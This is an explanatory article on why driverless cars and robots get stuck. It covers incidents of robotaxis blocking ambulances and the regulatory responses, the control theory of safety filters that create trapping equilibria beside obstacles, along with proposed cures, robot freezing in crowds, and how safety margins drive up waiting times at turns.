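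The public record does not show why the cars that still had power stayed stopped. Some may have been blocked, like the human drivers around them. Others may have had room to creep forward through the crowd but stayed put because of a filter or because the planning software was too cautious. Distinguishing between those two causes would require the car's log of what its software proposed and what command reached the wheels, since video shows only that the car was stationary.

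### Ambulances and fire engines

In Austin, a single Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting at a bar on 1 March 2026. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* reports that the car froze, that a police officer eventually had to drive it out of the way, and that precious minutes were lost. An official quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said that the matter was resolved quickly and "without a significant impact to patient care". Again, the public record does not establish what stopped the car. The ambulance crew could not have told whether the cause was a veto, an unanswered request for assistance or a planner that found no way round.

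Local officials had complained about driverless cars before. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes the incident as the latest in a series in which driverless cars in Austin blocked traffic, ignored police officers and illegally passed school buses. HotHardware also reports that San Francisco fire officials have described cars that froze and trapped emergency vehicles inside their stations. Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the first one cannot determine how to proceed, the rest stop behind it and block the road.

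On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, addressed the complaints in a letter to developers. It described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that falls short even when no part has broken.

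The letter covers two faults, driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Making a filter quicker to brake might help with the first, since the car should have stopped or turned away earlier. It would probably make the second worse, since the car has already stopped and needs to move.

### Where a vehicle may stop, and for how long

Some of these stops may formally have been successes, because the definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable, stopped state and doesn't specify a location. A car stopped in the middle lane of an overpass meets the definition just as one on the hard shoulder does, although it is in far more danger from the traffic behind it. The definition also sets no time limit for removing the vehicle, so a car can reach the condition within seconds and remain in it for hours.

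A rule against harmful stops would have to add something to the definition, such as a permitted place, a time limit or a duty to make way for others. Recent California rules give the companies new duties when their cars get in the way. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), and the provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

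Since that date, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, manufacturers must also report immobilised vehicles, depending on the type of permit they hold. A notice may influence the next software update, but the process is too slow to clear a stopped car from an ambulance's path.

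A state law, AB 1777, lets first responders in an emergency mark off an area that driverless vehicles must avoid. At a city hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30 seconds he said the law requires with the roughly 50 minutes one dispatcher had spent on Waymo's hotline during the power cut.

California's new emergency provisions were three days old when the cars got stuck at the fireworks. In his letter, Lurie asked that companies also be required to prove, before they deploy their cars, that they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns during major events. He has little power to impose this himself because the state, not the city, regulates driverless vehicles.

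Federal rules are less developed. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting new safety guidance. The agency's July letter called developers to meetings by the end of that month and threatened enforcement in general terms. It also said that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for doing the same, and that the agency had not opened a formal investigation by mid-July. In March, Senator Edward Markey had asked the agency to investigate remote assistance. Standards for it vary widely between companies, according to Markey (2026).

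### Counting the stops

California has had an official measure of failed progress since November 2024, when its Public Utilities Commission defined a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. The commission said in the decision that its programmes had not until then required companies to submit detailed information about cars that "are not moving when they should be".

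The definition is a version of bounded progress that sets, by rule, a two-minute limit after which a stationary car counts as stuck. The commission uses it only for reporting, so a car that exceeds the limit is added to a total but doesn't have to move. The total also counts a three-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one.

The second half of the definition is harder to apply than the first, because it requires judging whether the car could have gone on without help, not just timing 120 seconds. Waymo argues that nobody can make that judgment with certainty in every case without an expert review of each stop. The objection has some force. If a remote assistant answers after 130 seconds, just as the traffic ahead clears, the log alone may not show whether the car needed the assistant or only a clear road.

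Outsiders see little of the data. Within days of the power cut, a California regulator said it was looking into the stalled cars, as Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo still treated the number of stops as confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the criticism this drew. Waymo voluntarily released the total three weeks later but continued to claim confidentiality for the regular quarterly reports. San Francisco therefore does not know where the 1,593 stops took place or how long each lasted, so it cannot check, for example, whether they cluster near fire stations or Waymo's depots.

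The city has asked the commission to reject such claims of confidentiality and to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The commission's next decision will not settle either request. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed on 4 September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The commissioners can approve it on 8 October 2026 at the earliest, and it has no legal effect until they do.

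### The companies' reply

Waymo responds to critics by citing its injury record. It estimates that through the end of 2025 its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, 83% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reports these figures, reviewed recent crash reports and found them consistent with the company's claims. It concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78 serious crashes reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. A Waymo representative told the March hearing that crashes with serious injuries or worse were down by 88% in San Francisco.

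If these estimates are roughly right, they are a strong argument for having such cars on the road even if they sometimes get stuck, since most people would accept many two-minute delays to prevent one serious injury. They are a weaker argument for the stops themselves, because the driving system differs from human drivers in many ways besides its readiness to stop. Human drivers sometimes drink or look at their phones, for instance. The estimates also count only crashes, so they leave out harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

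To justify a cautious rule, a company would have to show that injuries rise when it relaxes that rule and changes nothing else. Waymo has published no such comparison for its confirmation requests at dark traffic lights. After the power cut, it decided to reduce these requests so that its cars cross such intersections "more decisively", which suggests that it did not expect injuries to rise.

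## How can a filter trap a vehicle beside an obstacle, and can the trap be removed?

Control theory shows that a filter can stop a vehicle beside an obstacle and keep it there, even if the way round is clear and the driving software alone would reach the goal from any starting point in open space. Several vehicles can also block one another with no obstacle present. The public record does not show whether a filter held any of the cars in San Francisco, Wuhan or Austin. Engineers can often remove a trap beside an obstacle by changing the driving software or the filter, or by adding a route planner, but no continuous control law can guide a vehicle around a bounded obstacle from every starting point.

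### Where the correction cancels the command

Take a robot on a flat floor that can move in any direction, so that its velocity equals its command: dx/dt = u. Its position is x = (x1, x2) in metres, and its goal is the origin. A round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres is centred at (0, 3). The nominal controller commands, in metres per second,

> u_nom = −(6x1, x2)

On an empty floor, this controller brings the robot to the goal from any starting point. It reduces the sideways error x1 six times as fast as x2, so the robot first lines up with the vertical axis and then drives along it. If the robot starts far enough above the disc-shaped obstacle, this path leads straight into it.

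The filter is the standard CBF filter, with the barrier function

> h = ½ · (distance to the disc's centre)² − ½ · 1.5²

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest. Here it is the arrow from the disc's centre to the robot. When the nominal command fails the check, the filter adds m times this arrow to the command, with m just large enough for the result to pass. The correction therefore pushes the robot straight away from the centre and leaves its velocity along the edge unchanged.

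At the top of the disc, (0, 4.5), the nominal command is (0, −4.5) and the arrow is (0, 1.5). The robot is on the edge, where h = 0 and must not fall, so the filter has to remove the whole approach speed. That takes m = 3:

> (0, −4.5) + 3 · (0, 1.5) = (0, 0)

The robot stops. The nominal controller goes on commanding 4.5 metres per second towards the goal, and the filter goes on cancelling it.

A small push does not free the robot. If the robot sits a small distance s to the right of the top, the nominal command pulls it left at 6s. The arrow from the centre leans slightly to the right, so the correction pushes the robot right at 3s. The robot therefore moves left at 3s, and the sideways error shrinks at a rate of 3 per second. A robot that reaches the edge near the top ends up at the top.

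The edge has two more resting points. Away from the vertical axis, the sideways components cancel only if m = 6. The vertical components then cancel only if x2 = 6(x2 − 3), which gives x2 = 3.6. The points on the edge at that height are about (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6). Both are saddles, points that paths approach from some directions and leave in others. To see how the three points fit together, let φ be the robot's angle from the top of the disc. Along the part of the edge where the filter is active,

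> dφ/dt = sin φ · (2 − 5 cos φ)

The right-hand side is negative for angles below 66 degrees, where cos φ = 0.4, and positive above. A robot on the edge less than 66 degrees from the top slides back up into the trap. One further round slides down, leaves the disc near the bottom and reaches the goal. The lowest point, (0, 1.5), is not a resting point, because the nominal command there points away from the disc.

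The disc and its numbers come from *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020), which uses a related program, discussed below, instead of a filter on a fixed nominal command. In the paper's simulation, even a robot that started well off to one side, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal.

### The general condition, and what retuning does

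Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the condition for any system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u whose nominal controller reaches the goal from everywhere when there is no filter. Let F(x) be the velocity under the nominal command. A point other than the goal is a resting point of the filtered system if and only if

> h(x) = 0 and F(x) = −m · g G⁻¹ gᵀ ∇h(x) for some m > 0

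The filter uses the matrix G to weigh changes to different parts of the command. For the robot, g and G are both the identity, and the condition is that the robot is on the edge and its nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle. In general, "straight into" means directly against the direction in which the filter can push.

Such points must lie on the edge, where h is zero. If the filter leaves the command unchanged, the system rests only where the nominal controller would, which is at the goal. If the filter changes the command, it holds dh/dt at exactly −α(h). At rest dh/dt is zero, so α(h) is zero, and therefore so is h.

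Mestres and colleagues show that changing h or α does not move the resting points as long as the safe set stays the same, so the robot would still get stuck at (0, 4.5). This is because every valid h has a gradient perpendicular to the edge, and every α is zero at zero. For example, doubling h doubles the arrow and halves m to 1.5, so their product is unchanged. A wider safety margin changes the safe set, but it only moves the trap outwards, to (0, 5) for a radius of 2 metres.

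Retuning α can still change which starts end in the trap. With α(h) = h, the filter is active everywhere above the disc and deflects the robot long before it reaches the disc. A calculation with the equations above shows that every start higher than x2 = 3.7 then ends at (0, 4.5), however far to the side it is. With α(h) = 50h, the filter acts much later. The robot from (4, 4) then follows its nominal path until it is beside the disc and below the saddle, slides down and reaches the goal. The gentler setting, α(h) = h, gives a smoother ride but traps far more starts in this example. Starts close to the vertical axis get stuck with either setting.

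A point's *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which a system ends up at that point. Two filters with the same safety proof and resting points can have very different regions of attraction, so an engineer cannot tell from a list of resting points how often a vehicle will get stuck.

### Changing the driving software

Suppose the nominal controller closes both errors at the same rate, u_nom = −(x1, x2), so it drives in a straight line to the goal. At (0, 4.5) it still commands (0, −4.5), and the filter still cancels this with m = 3. But at a distance s to the right, the nominal command pulls left at only s while the correction pushes right at 3s, so the sideways error grows at a rate of 2 per second. The point is now a saddle, and only a robot that starts exactly on the vertical axis above the disc gets stuck.

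| Nominal command | Multiplier m at (0, 4.5) | Sideways error near that point | Other resting points on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(6x1, x2) | 3 | Shrinks at rate 3 | Two saddles |
| −(x1, x2) | 3 | Grows at rate 2 | None |
| −(x1, 6x2) | 18 | Grows at rate 17 | None |

The first and third controllers have the same two rates of error decay, 6 and 1, but on different axes. These rates alone do not distinguish the controllers, yet near the obstacle the first gets stuck from a whole region of starting points and the third almost never does. Mestres and colleagues prove that for linear planar systems with a round obstacle and a command for each direction, any pair of negative rates can come from one nominal controller that gives an attracting trap or another that gives only a single saddle.

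The size of the obstacle also matters. For a disc of radius r whose centre lies at distance d from the goal, and a controller with rate a along the line to the goal and rate b across it, their classification reduces to a simple test. The point behind the disc attracts if

> (b − a) · r > a · d

With a = 1, b = 6 and d = 3, the threshold for a trap is an obstacle radius of 0.6 metres. The same software and filter gets past a post but gets stuck behind a van, so a test course with only small obstacles would not reveal the fault. For the 1.5-metre disc, a trap exists only if the sideways rate is more than three times the forward rate. Strong sideways correction is desirable in a car because it keeps the car in the middle of its lane, but it also pulls the car back behind anything parked in the lane.

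Changing the filter's weighting G can have the same effect as changing the controller. If the filter gives squared sideways changes one third the weight of squared forward changes, the sideways part of its correction triples relative to the forward part. With the original command −(6x1, x2), the correction near the top then pushes right at 9s against the command's pull of 6s, and the trap becomes a saddle. This works only for vehicles with more than one command to trade off, because with a single command G is a single number and drops out of the filter's solution.

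Saddles are much less of a problem than traps, but they can delay a robot. With equal rates, a robot that reaches the top of the disc one millimetre off the axis needs about four seconds to slide round to the side. Sensor noise would normally cause an offset of that size.

### Why one resting point remains

Tuning always leaves at least one saddle. Mestres and colleagues show that in the plane, around one bounded and connected obstacle, the number of undesired equilibria is always odd. If l of them are saddles, l − 1 are attracting, for a total of 2l − 1. This count excludes borderline cases that are neither. The first controller in the table has l = 2, with two saddles and one trap, and the other two have l = 1, with one saddle and no trap.

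The count cannot be zero, for a topological reason that Daniel Koditschek established for robot navigation in 1987. In a long row of starting positions behind the obstacle, robots at the left end pass it on the left and robots at the right end pass it on the right. If the control law is continuous, neighbouring starts lead to neighbouring paths, so the positions from which robots pass on the left form an open part of the row, and so do those from which they pass on the right. Two open parts that don't overlap cannot cover the whole row, so from at least one position in between, a robot passes on neither side and never reaches its destination.

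From that start, the vehicle could in principle circle endlessly instead of stopping. But in the plane, a linear α with a steep enough slope rules out closed loops, so a path that stays within a bounded area must come to rest. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a single unstable resting point as the best behaviour one can expect when the safe set has a hole in it.

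This limit does not apply to a vehicle inside a closed area, such as a walled yard that contains the goal and no obstacles. The number of undesired equilibria there is even, and half of them are saddles. The number can be zero, but it isn't always. In one example from Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is an obstacle-free round room with a radius of about 3.2, and the robot can again move in any direction. The nominal controller couples the two coordinates, so its paths to the goal curve widely. On some of these paths, the filter permanently stops the robot at (3, 3), against the wall.

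Dented obstacles are harder to deal with than discs. Mestres and colleagues place a peanut-shaped obstacle broadside between the robot and the goal, so that one of its dents faces the robot. The bottom of the dent attracts nearby robots for every pair of positive rates, equal or not. In their plotted case the obstacle is about 8.7 units wide and the dent only 0.7 deep. To get out, the robot would first have to move away from the goal, which a controller of this type never commands. They also construct an example with a U-shaped obstacle and a linear system with a single command, in which the trap attracts nearby states under every linear nominal controller that stabilises the system. A nonlinear controller might avoid it.

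### Vehicles that keep moving and never arrive

In three dimensions, a filtered system can circle forever. Mestres and colleagues give the example of a ball of radius 1 centred two units from the goal. Without the filter, the system spirals in towards the axis through the ball as it approaches the goal. With the filter, the system also has a closed orbit on the far side of the ball, a ring of radius about 0.92 that it travels round every 6.3 time units. This livelock exists for every choice of h and α. However, a system that starts slightly off this orbit moves away from it along the ball's surface, just as the robot moves away from the two saddles on the disc, so hardly any starting points lead to endless circling.

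A filter can also drive a vehicle further and further from its goal. This happens with systems that have fewer commands than state variables, such as a car whose position and speed both depend on one acceleration command. Mestres and colleagues prove that every such linear system has a safe set for which some starting states go off to infinity under any controller that keeps the system in the set. One example that meets their conditions is a car on a straight track with position p, speed v, a goal at p = 0, and the rule v ≥ p − 1. The rule allows the car to stand still at the goal, but past p = 1 it requires a positive speed. That speed carries the car further from the goal, which raises the minimum speed again, so the car never comes back even though the filter enforces the rule correctly.

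That rule is contrived, but a minimum-speed rule meant to ensure progress could have a similar flaw. For bounded obstacles, one remedy is to make α linear and steep enough that every path from a chosen bounded set of starting points stays bounded.

### A program in which progress yields to safety

A natural response is to put progress into the filter's own calculation. Aaron Ames and colleagues did this with a *control Lyapunov function*, a function V of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that some command can always make fall. V measures how far the system still has to go, and the command should reduce it. As Reis and colleagues restate it, the program is:

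> choose u and s that minimise ‖u‖² + p·s², subject to dV/dt ≤ −c(V) + s and dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function c, like α, is zero at zero and increases from there. The first constraint enforces progress and the second enforces safety. The slack variable s relaxes only the first, with a penalty set by the positive number p, so if the two constraints conflict, the filter gives up progress rather than safety.

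The safety and progress constraints conflict behind the disc. Suppose V = 3x1² + ½x2², whose steepest descent is the earlier command −(6x1, x2), and c(V) = V. At (0, 4.5), V is 10.125 and its gradient is (0, 4.5). Without slack, the progress constraint requires a vertical speed of −2.25 or less, while the safety constraint requires zero or more, so no command satisfies both. With slack, the solution is u = 0 and s = 10.125. The robot stands still, and s equals the amount of progress given up.

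Raising the penalty p on the slack does not remove the trap, because the slack can shrink only if the robot moves down into the disc, which the safety constraint rules out whatever the value of p. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) prove in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that such a point remains for every p if the gradients of V and h point the same way there and the system's own drift does not carry it away from the obstacle.

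According to Reis and colleagues, the point attracts the robot when the contour of V through that point bends more sharply than the edge of the obstacle. At (0, 4.5), the contour is the narrow end of an ellipse, with a radius of curvature of 0.75 metres compared with 1.5 metres for the disc, so the robot gets stuck. For V = ½x1² + ½x2², the contour is a circle with a radius of 4.5 metres, and nearly every robot slides off.

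The program can also stop a vehicle in open space, which the standard filter cannot do. Tan and Dimarogonas give the example of a robot with the unstable dynamics dx/dt = x + u. Because the program minimises the size of the command as well as the slack, the robot stops at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal, or about 1.4 units when p = 1. A larger p brings the robot closer to the goal but never all the way.

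### Five ways to remove the trap

The cures differ in what they guarantee, and most of the guarantees fall short of "the vehicle arrives".

| Cure | What it guarantees | Systems and obstacles | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the Lyapunov function (Reis and colleagues) | No resting points on the obstacle's edge, if the program always has a solution | Full-rank g; convex barrier function | An extra state and an extra constraint |
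| Modified program (Tan and Dimarogonas) | The goal attracts nearby starts; no resting points in open space except the goal | General nonlinear systems whose motion is linear in the command | A nominal controller matched to V; traps on the edge can remain |
| Circulation term | No standstill where the term is active | Vehicles that can move along the obstacle's edge | Detours, and a choice of side |
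| Training through the filter (Chen and colleagues) | The nominal controller stays stable during training | Linear systems with linear controllers | Many simulated runs; no proof that the trap goes |
| Route planner above the filter | A clear route, if one exists and the planner searches fully | Any shape on the map | An accurate map, computing time and replanning |

At (0, 4.5) the robot is stuck because the steepest way down the Lyapunov function V leads straight into the disc. Reis and colleagues let the program rotate V around the goal while the robot drives, and add a third constraint that keeps the gradients of V and h from lining up near the obstacle's edge. The direction of steepest descent then gains a sideways component, and the robot slides around the disc. In their simulations, every path they plotted for the disc reached the goal, including the one from (4, 4), and the method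 also worked for two nonlinear systems.

Their theorem covers systems with a full-rank g, such as a robot that can move in any direction, and convex barrier functions. It shows that no resting points remain on the edge, but not that the robot arrives, since it could keep moving without getting there. V must also not be perfectly round, because rotating a round V changes nothing. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the method assumes rather than proves that its program always has a solution. This is a serious gap for a runtime filter, which must send a command in every cycle.

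Tan and Dimarogonas modify the program by keeping both constraints but minimising the change to a nominal controller that already satisfies the progress constraint, instead of minimising the command itself. This removes the compromise that left the robot short of the goal. The only assumptions about the system are a valid V and h and a condition that keeps the command continuous. They also estimate the region of attraction, the set of starts from which the robot is certain to reach the goal. In one example, with a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 2 centred four units from the goal, this region includes every permitted start within 3.3 units of the goal, compared with 2 units under a method by Pol Mestres and Jorge Cortés.

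The modified program does not remove the trap behind the disc. The paper acknowledges that paths may still end on the edge of the obstacle, and in its example a robot can get stuck at (0, 6). That point is only a saddle, which most nearby paths move away from, because the nominal controller in the example drives straight at the goal. With the nominal controller −(6x1, x2) and the 1.5-metre disc, the modified program still has a resting point at (0, 4.5), and nearby paths still converge to it.

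**Circulation and modulation.** A circulation term requires the vehicle to move along the obstacle's edge at a minimum speed whenever it is close to the obstacle. If the robot must slide clockwise around the disc at half a metre per second or more, it leaves (0, 4.5) at once and reaches the saddle on the right after about 3.5 seconds. From there, the nominal command moves it down. The robot leaves the disc near the bottom, where the nominal command points away from the disc.

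Someone has to choose which way the vehicle goes around the obstacle. If the choice is clockwise, a robot that meets the disc on the left, where it would have slid down without help, must climb back over the top. Going clockwise might also lead a car into oncoming traffic. The topological limit still applies, so if the requirement fades out continuously with distance, vehicles from some exceptional starting points still fail to arrive, although they no longer get stuck on the edge. Following the edge also leads a vehicle out of a dent, but with a hooked obstacle it may stop following the edge too early and drive straight back in.

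Modulation, a milder version, multiplies the nominal velocity by a matrix that shrinks the component pointing at the obstacle and stretches the component along the edge. At (0, 4.5), the velocity has no component along the edge to stretch. Next to that point it has one, but that component leads back to the trap, so stretching it makes the robot return faster. Modulation alone therefore suits controllers that head straight for the goal, since they get stuck only at a saddle.

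Chen and colleagues, in a paper from April 2026, keep the safe set fixed and train the nominal controller, the slope of α and the weighting G together. They simulate the filtered system from many starting points and penalise paths that stay far from the goal. An ordinary training method might pass through a controller that is unstable even without the filter, which would make the simulated penalty diverge. Their method keeps every intermediate controller stabilising, so an engineer can stop training at any point and still have a usable controller.

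They report that training can remove attracting traps in simulated obstacle-avoidance problems. One way to do this on the disc would be to bring the sideways rate below three times the forward rate. Success is not guaranteed, because the theory covers only convergence to the neighbourhood of a point that satisfies the usual conditions for a local optimum, and such a point may still have a trap. Training cannot work for the U-shaped obstacle described above, because the trap there attracts under every controller, slope and weighting the method can choose. The result also depends on the obstacles in the simulation, and a car meets new ones on every trip.

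**A route planner above the filter** looks at the whole map and gives the nominal controller a series of waypoints. For a robot at (0, 6), it could choose (2.5, 3) and then the goal. Both straight legs stay at least 1.9 metres from the disc's centre, and the route is 7.8 metres long. If the nominal controller heads straight for each waypoint, the only resting point during the first leg is a saddle on the left side of the disc, at about (−1.5, 3), far from the robot's path. A planner can also lead a vehicle out of a dent by sending it away from the goal for a while.

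The planner avoids the topological limit because its choice between left and right is discontinuous. Two robots a centimetre apart may receive opposite routes. This is harmless if each robot keeps to its route, but a planner that chooses afresh in every cycle may keep switching sides and leave the robot stuck behind the disc. The planner must therefore store its choice and change it only for a good reason. Tan and Dimarogonas list this kind of control, which mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions, among the open problems for combining safety with convergence from almost every starting point.

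Of the five cures, a planner is the most natural for a road vehicle, because driving software normally plans a path around obstacles anyway. If the nominal path already keeps clear of the lorry, the filter has nothing to cancel. The trap returns when the planner and the filter use different margins around the lorry. Suppose the planner gives the disc a radius of 1.3 metres and places a waypoint at (1.4, 3), while the filter still enforces a radius of 1.5 metres. The robot stops at (1.5, 3), ten centimetres short of its waypoint, and a push along the edge dies away at about 0.9 per second. A planner that waits for the robot to reach the waypoint exactly will never issue the next one. Using the same margin in both components avoids this, and so does counting a waypoint as reached from slightly further away.

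## Why does a cautious vehicle freeze among people and traffic it cannot predict?

To keep a vehicle clear of moving people, a filter must predict where they will be. If it predicts each person separately and avoids every place that any of them might reach, those places can soon block every way forward. The vehicle then stops, even if the people would have let it through. A route planner cannot help here as it did with the disc, because the predictions leave no clear route.

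Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. They studied path planners, but a filter that checks commands against the same predictions has the same problem.

### Why better forecasts do not cure it

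A simple predictor assumes that a person keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from random changes. Its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. Suppose a tracker measures a walker's position and velocity with standard errors of 0.1 metres and 0.3 m/s. Five seconds ahead, the standard error of the predicted position is √(0.1² + (0.3 · 5)²), or about 1.5 metres. A filter that stays three standard errors away from the predicted position must then avoid a disc about 9 metres across for one person.

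Such discs soon cover the robot's position too. Standing still passes the check only because many safety rules count a stopped vehicle as safe even if somebody walks into it.

Much of the early research tried to prevent freezing by predicting each person's path more accurately. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction raises the crowd density at which a robot freezes but does not remove the limit. Even if the robot knew everybody's future path exactly, its planner would treat those paths as fixed and look for a short route that avoids them. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining route gets longer or riskier, until every route runs into somebody. When the predictions are uncertain, the robot freezes at a lower density.

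For example, three people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide, with half a metre between neighbours. The robot is 0.6 metres wide, so it does not fit through any gap, however precisely it predicts their paths. If two neighbours each moved 20 centimetres away from the other, the gap between them would be 0.9 metres and the robot could pass. People do this for one another all the time. The "perfect" forecast leaves out this cooperation because it describes what people would do if the robot were not there.

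### A forecast that includes the reaction

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The method, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate probability distribution over each path and multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

> p(all paths) ∝ ψ · p(robot's path) · p(first person's path) · … · p(last person's path)

For every pair of paths and every time step, ψ contains the factor 1 − α · exp(−d²/(2h²)), where d is the distance between the two positions. The parameter h sets how much room the people and the robot normally leave each other, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they collide, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at distance 3h. This makes collisions very improbable but keeps futures likely in which everyone bends their path a little. The robot finds the most probable joint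 future, takes the first step of its own path in it, then measures again and repeats. In the corridor, that future can be one in which two people move apart and the robot goes between them.

Trautman first tested the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In ten runs, the planner received the start and destination of a real pedestrian who had walked through an oncoming crowd. It chose nearly the same path as the pedestrian, while a planner without the interaction term usually went far around the crowd. The method thus anticipated the opening that the pedestrian had created, but the test could not show that people would make one for a robot, because people in a recording cannot react to one.

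Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of busy floor. The robot wore a sun hat to make it more noticeable. An operator stopped it if it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

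Without the interaction term, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe. With the term, 28% of 89 were, and a version that also modelled where people were heading, such as the pizza counter, reduced this to 19% of 108. Without the term, the robot often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but it could not steer precisely enough to do this safely.

They also tested a reactive planner that resembles a runtime filter more closely. It drove straight towards the goal and, ten times a second, chose the highest speed at which the predicted risk of collision was acceptable. It was always safe, by design, but when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and waited for people to leave. Human operators steering the same robot by remote control had no unsafe runs and got through crowds that stopped the reactive planner.

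The cafeteria results support the claim that modelling reactions matters, but the method was unsafe in 19% of runs, which is far too often for a car. The operator also walked within a few metres of the robot, which Trautman and colleagues think probably influenced the crowd.

Later field tests support the same conclusion, with similar reservations. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) combines prediction and planning in one optimisation that models how people respond to the robot. The robot covered nearly 7 kilometres in two hours, indoors and outdoors, at an average speed close to a slow walk. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports no freezing or collisions in 20 trials in a science museum on a crowded holiday, often with around ten people in the way. However, its robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may give more room to a robot accompanied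 by a person.

### When people do not cooperate

A larger laboratory study casts doubt on how much a robot can rely on people to cooperate. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two participants at a time built block towers at tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the tables. The robot used the same controller with five prediction methods, including no prediction, a neural network, and a planner that assumes people share the work of avoiding collisions.

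Smaller prediction errors did not make the humans and the robot more productive. The cooperative planner and the neural network both had lower combined productivity than the robot that ignored people, partly because participants did less than the robot to avoid collisions. In Michigan, where the robot was small, participants on average moved slightly *towards* a collision with it, often reaching around it to place a block. As a result, the robot sometimes got stuck beside a table.

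These findings show that the assumed reaction to the robot has to match what people actually do. People in a cafeteria queue may step aside for a robot in a sun hat, but people with a task to finish may not. The findings don't support predicting people's movements separately from the robot's, because a forecast that ignores the robot would also miss people reaching around it.

If the planner predicts that two people will move apart to let the robot through, but the runtime filter still predicts each person's motion separately, the filter will reject the planner's path and the robot will freeze anyway. The filter therefore has to predict people's reactions too, and that prediction becomes an assumption of the safety proof.

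### How much waiting a margin costs

A car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic has a similar problem, and its waiting time is easy to calculate. Suppose oncoming cars arrive at random at a rate of q = 0.25 per second, or one every four seconds on average, and never slow down for the waiting car. The turn takes 6 seconds. The filter lets the car go only if the next oncoming car is at least τ seconds away, so the margin is τ − 6 seconds.

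A random gap is long enough with probability exp(−qτ). On average, exp(qτ) − 1 gaps are therefore too short before a suitable one comes. Multiplying this number by the average length of the short gaps gives

> mean wait = (exp(qτ) − qτ − 1) / q

| Required gap τ | Margin | Gaps that are long enough | Mean wait | Waits over two minutes | Mean wait with twice the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
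| 6 s | None | 22% | 8 s | Almost none | 32 s |
| 7 s | 1 s | 17% | 12 s | Almost none | 57 s |
| 12 s | 6 s | 5% | 64 s | 16% | 13 minutes |
| 20 s | 14 s | 0.7% | 570 s | 81% | 12 hours |

The wait grows exponentially with the margin. The first second of margin adds four seconds of waiting, but at τ = 20, one more second would add almost three minutes. An engineer who adds a few seconds for safety can therefore turn a usable car into one that blocks the junction. A margin that works on a quiet street can also fail at rush hour, because the exponent contains the product qτ.

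If oncoming cars arrive at random, a long enough gap eventually comes with probability one, so even the car with τ = 20 satisfies "eventually turns". The car waits forever if no gap ever reaches τ, for instance when oncoming cars arrive steadily ten seconds apart and the filter requires a gap of twelve.

The car waits much less if some drivers react to it. Suppose one oncoming driver in ten slows down to let the car turn, and the filter recognises this and lets the car go. The mean wait then falls from 64 to 22 seconds for τ = 12, and from 570 to 36 seconds for τ = 20. However large the margin, the mean wait stays below 40 seconds, because a driver who yields comes along every 40 seconds on average. If the filter's forecast leaves out yielding, the mean waits stay at 64 and 570 seconds.

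### Smaller margins from probabilities and traffic rules

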